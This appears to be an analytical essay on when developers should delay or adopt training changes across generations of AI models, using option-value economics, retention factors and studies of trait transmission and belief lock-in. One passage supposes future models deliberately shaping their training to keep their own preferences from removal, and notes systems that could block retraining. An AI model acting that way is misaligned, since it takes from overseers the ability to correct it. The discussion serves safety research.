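The value of what an owner can learn by waiting is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always do what they would have done anyway. This value depends only on average outcomes, so it exists even for an owner who is indifferent to risk. But as Fisher points out, postponing a decision gains nothing if the owner learns nothing in the meantime.

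Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding. They count the value of this lost chance as part of the factory's cost, so it can be right to postpone a project even if its expected profit is positive.

### A possible defect over ten generations

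The same reasoning applies to a lineage of models. Suppose a change to the training recipe has a benefit of 1 in each of ten generations. There is a 10% chance that it also has a hidden defect, which does 5 units of harm per generation. The developer finds any defect after one generation, either by using the change or by testing it before adopting it. It then drops the change, but a share s of the harm remains in every later generation.

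If the developer adopts the change now, there is a 90% chance of gaining 10 in total. There is a 10% chance that the first generation yields 1 − 5 = −4 and each of the other nine still loses 5s. Adopting now is therefore worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4 − 45s) = 8.6 − 4.5s.

If the developer waits one generation, it adopts the change only if the change is sound, and gains 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Adopting at once is better by 0.5 if the developer can remove the defect completely, but waiting is better once s exceeds about 11%.

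This result depends on the test revealing the defect. If waiting would not reveal it, the developer would take the same risk a generation later, for an expected value of 7.7 − 4s, which is worse than adopting now for any s from 0 to 1. A developer who postpones a change without examining it loses a generation of benefits without learning whether the change is defective.

Waiting is better when the chance of a defect is above 1/(5 + 45s), where s is the share of the harm that remains. This threshold falls as s rises.

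| Share of the harm that remains | Chance of a defect above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| All | 2% |

A fixed share s is a simplification. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that an effect can fade by default or because someone works to reverse it. If the developer drops the change and each later generation retains a fraction r of the previous generation's harm, those generations lose 5r, 5r² and so on. Waiting is better once r is slightly above one half. At r = 0.9, roughly the retention rate for owl mentions after the first handover in Vo and colleagues' lineages, adopting now is worth only 5.8.

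Adopting now can be the developer's better choice even when the option value is positive. When s is 5%, waiting is worth 8.1 with the test and 7.5 without it, so the information is worth 0.6. But adopting now is worth more than either, at about 8.4. When s is 50%, the information is worth 2.4, and waiting is better because it is worth 8.1, compared with 6.35 for adopting now.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that Fisher's quasi-option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, though Fisher treated them as equivalent. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning for someone who waits, which is 0.6 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the gain from being able to wait, compared with having to choose between acting now and never acting. It is zero in the first case and 1.75 in the second. Only Dixit and Pindyck's value directly shows whether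 waiting is worthwhile.

In practice, estimates of the harm may matter more than either concept. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In the ten-generation example, if the harm from the defect were 10 per generation instead of 5, waiting would be at least as good as adopting for every value of s.

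### The footprint of an early change

An early change has more generations in which to act. If a change has a strength of 1 when the developer makes it and the retention factor is r, its total footprint over n generations is

1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (1 − r^n)/(1 − r).

With a retention factor of 0.9, the footprint is 6.5 over ten remaining generations and 1.9 over two, a ratio of about 3.4. With a retention factor of 0.5, the footprints are 2.0 and 1.5, a ratio of about 1.3. If the change doesn't fade at all, the ratio is 5.

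How much extra weight an early decision deserves therefore depends mainly on how much of a trait each generation keeps, which varies greatly between traits and ways of passing them on. If a trait halves with each generation, changing it early has hardly more total effect than changing it late.

A large footprint is a reason to put more effort into getting early decisions right, but it is not in itself a reason to delay them, because it magnifies good changes as well as bad ones. When Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI to pretraining, much of the benefit survived later training. A developer who had postponed that change would have lost the benefit in every model built in the meantime.

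### Late detection and many descendants

The example assumed that a defect shows itself after one generation. Real faults can take longer, as OpenAI's goblins did.

Suppose ordinary use reveals the defect after three generations, so that adopting now is worth 7.8 − 3.5s. If a dedicated test would find the defect in one generation, testing first is still worth 8.1, which is better even if removal is complete. But if the developer would also have to wait three generations to find it, waiting is worth only 6.3 and is better than adopting now only when s is above 43%. Late detection is therefore a stronger argument for better tests than for delay. A developer could also adopt the change and run the test at the same time.

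Some faults may take time to appear, no matter how hard a developer looks. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish between learning from wider use of a technology and learning as time passes. They note that some side effects may become visible only after enough time, even if the technology is used more widely.

An early model may also have many descendants. If each model serves as the starting point for two others and the retention factor is 0.9, the trait weakens in each new model, but its total strength across each generation is 1.8 times that of the previous one. This figure overstates the harm if most descendants have few users. The larger problem is that the original developer can't repair models that other companies have built from its weights or data. DeepSeek, for example, could not have removed R1's sentence patterns from the descendants that other groups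 trained. Extra care is therefore most justified just before a developer publishes weights or data, whether or not they come early in a lineage.

### AI systems that help train their successors

When GPT-4 was current, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler proposed a research agenda on supervising "AIs improving AIs". They worried that each model would shape the training of the next, so that small problems could grow while people understood the results less and less.

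In one of their examples, a model with a slight bias against a group of people cleans its own training data by removing text it considers implausible. It removes favourable text about the group more often than hostile text. The next model learns from what is left, becomes more biased and filters more harshly. Pope and his colleagues expect the same could happen to factual beliefs, political attitudes and writing styles. An outsider could start the process deliberately by prompting a chatbot to express an opinion and giving the answer a high rating.

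The experiments on repeated training give this argument limited support. In Roe and colleagues' chains, traits grew reliably only when preference training favoured the newer model's answers. Pope's example also includes selection, since the biased model decides which texts to keep, but Roe and colleagues' chains had no such filter. It is not yet known whether a slightly biased model that filters texts this way would make its successors more biased.

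Pope and his colleagues also suspect that changes to training data are riskier than changes to algorithms, which they think seldom favour particular values. This is plausible for a new network design but not for all training code, because some code can encourage padded answers or expose a model's reasoning to its graders.

Their agenda includes a way to look for changes that nobody thought to test for. Researchers would collect texts from a model before and after fine-tuning, group them by content, and ask another model to label the groups. If a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came mostly from the fine-tuned model, they would have found an unexpected fondness for geese. This method might have caught the goblins early. It would probably miss a preference that appears only under a particular system prompt, as the owl preference did, unless researchers included that prompt.

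The agenda also raises the possibility that future models will know their outputs affect training and use this to preserve their own preferences. Such a model might protect a trait from removal, whereas the goblins and the owl preference spread without any model intending it. If that happened, retention factors measured in today's models would be a poor guide to retention in future ones.

### Feedback through users

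A model can also affect its successors by changing what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied a loop in which a model learns from its users, the users learn from the model, and the next version learns from the users. The paper defines lock-in as a belief becoming dominant and hard to change.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁ relative to its own evidence, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. The people don't realise that the AI's belief partly repeats their own, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a wrong answer if

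(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1,

and reaches the right one if the product is 1 or less.

This product acts as a multiplier on how much old evidence counts each time it goes round the loop. With 100 people and weights of 0.09, the product is 0.81, so old evidence counts for less each round and new measurements eventually correct any error. With weights of 0.11, it is 1.21, and after ten rounds the group counts an early measurement almost seven times as heavily as it did at first. New evidence then can't correct early errors, so those errors decide the outcome.

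Having millions of users may not be enough to exceed the threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and other sources of knowledge that don't depend on the users.

In simulations testing the idea, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano played people who consulted an authority, which was another copy that had access only to the group's beliefs. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the loop can work, but instructing a small language model to trust an authority is a poor substitute for observing people.

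The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users of a site that gave access to ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the team's main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three version updates. When the team followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The team says it doesn't know why these drops occurred.

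The hypothesis concerns people's beliefs rather than habits stored in weights. If it is right, users who adopted a belief from one model would bring it back in the text and ratings that train the next, so a developer would not break the loop by starting with a fresh base model and clean code. An opinion could spread this way, but a preference for sentence patterns is unlikely to.

### Values that could last indefinitely

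Forethought, a research organisation, argues more broadly for paying attention to early choices. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) give path dependence as one reply to the main objection to work on AI character. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how well the future goes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that digital minds could keep exactly the same values forever, whereas human values change as one generation replaces another.

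A developer can copy a finished model perfectly, with a retention factor of one, but retraining can weaken or change a trait even when nobody intends it. The argument therefore applies mainly to a system that somebody chooses to stop retraining, or that can prevent others from retraining it. It also suggests that the period to focus on is when such systems gain lasting power, which may not be the start of a lineage.

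Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* makes the more limited claim that developers can probably change noticeable, narrow behaviours by training against them, but may find it much harder to change abstract attitudes or goals quickly. The evidence partly supports this. Conmy could correct false denials about China without knowing their cause. In Baines and colleagues' work, a few contrary examples changed how an AI clerk acted but not the values it stated. Developers therefore have to check both a model's actions and its stated values.

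### Clean starting points and better repairs

Early choices are less binding if a developer can start again from a new base model or a stored checkpoint. In the ten-generation example, a clean checkpoint could bring s down to zero. The developer then has to repeat the lost training only if it finds a defect. If c is the loss from repeating that training, adopting now is worth 8.6 − 0.1c, which is better than waiting unless c is above 5, or five times what the change gains per generation. For a large lineage with good checkpoints, this is a strong argument against delaying every uncertain change.

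Restarting from a clean base model removes a fault only if the developer also keeps the faulty model's outputs and ratings out of later training data. In the owl lineages, every generation started from the same clean base model, and the preference was still passed on. A new model can also relearn the fault if the reward that caused it is still part of the training recipe.

Better removal methods may also appear, but expecting them is not enough to justify taking a risk now. Suppose half the harm remains for three generations after the developer finds the defect, and a new method then cuts this to a tenth. Adopting now is worth 7.55, rather than 6.35 without the new method, but waiting is worth more, at 8.1. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also allows for harms becoming harder to reduce once a technology is in wide use.

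### The cost of delay

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that whether society should delay adopting AI depends on how people learn about its harms. If only real use reveals a harm, people learn nothing about it by waiting, and faster adoption may be better. The same reasoning applies to adopting a change in a model lineage.

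His table shows how the chance to learn should affect the first stage of adoption. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to outweigh the harm on average.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Go faster | Optimists go slower, pessimists go faster |
| In a laboratory | No effect | Optimists go slower, no effect for pessimists |

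For example, a reversible change might bring 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also do 5 units of harm in each. If the developer learns nothing from using it, the change is worth adopting only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20%. If full use in the first period reveals the harm, so that the developer can stop before the second, the change is worth trying at any chance up to 33%.

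Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) are more cautious. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, they find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about risks over time. If the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster growth in those gains is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans attributes the disagreement mainly to their assumption that society learns about risks over time whether or not anyone uses the technology.

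AI developers can find some faults by testing a model before release, but they learn of others only through use. They can find padding by counting words, for example, but OpenAI started looking for GPT-5.1's verbal habits only after users complained. Developers should therefore test for the faults that tests can find and rely on limited use to reveal the others.

Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids irreversible spending but may allow irreversible warming. If the proposed change fixes a fault, each generation of delay lets that fault enter more weights and datasets. A developer who found that graders could see a model's reasoning, for example, would have little reason to delay correcting the code.

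### Whether later models matter more

The footprint calculation gives every generation equal weight. Later models are likely to be more capable, have more users and act with less supervision, so the same fault could do more harm in them. Redwood Research makes this argument about accidental training against reasoning.

Each figure in the table is the footprint of a change in the first of ten generations divided by that of an equally strong change in the ninth. A figure above one means the early change has the larger footprint.

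| Retention factor | All generations matter equally | Each matters 20% more than the last | Each matters 50% more than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

If importance grows by half with each generation, a change made in the ninth generation matters more than an early one, even when 90% of the trait survives each handover. An early change still matters more if it doesn't fade, because it reaches the important later models at full strength. A developer with limited time for testing should therefore prioritize early changes that are likely to last, such as settings and rewards copied into every new recipe, and keep enough time to test the most capable models thoroughly.

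### Trying a change before building on it

A developer can often use a change without making later models depend on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds no general rule favouring faster or slower adoption. A limited trial makes sense when it produces something that will still be useful after the current models are retired.

In Gans's model, a partial step can be valuable when adoption is irreversible. For example, suppose there are two periods and a change gains 1 but costs 5 if harmful, with a 20% chance of harm. The average gain is zero, so adopting the change fully at the start is worth no more than never adopting it. Adopting it at half scale first is worth 0.2, because the developer has a 50% chance of discovering any harm while only half the damage is permanent.

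In a model lineage, a developer could run such a trial by releasing a changed model to some users, storing its outputs separately, and training the successor from the unchanged model. The developer would then add the change to the next training recipe if it turned out well, and would have no later models to repair if it didn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit for cases in which a company may want to scale up a technology faster than is good for society, for instance because others bear some of the harm. The limit caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and the cap changes as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. A company that goes slower than the cap does so to keep its options open, which also benefits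 society in their model.

The proof assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down. This is realistic for weights that others have downloaded, but too pessimistic for a model that a developer can withdraw. A developer could apply the same idea by limiting how many models may start from a changed checkpoint or train on its outputs, and raising the limit as tests accumulate. It can enforce this limit only until it publishes the weights or the data.
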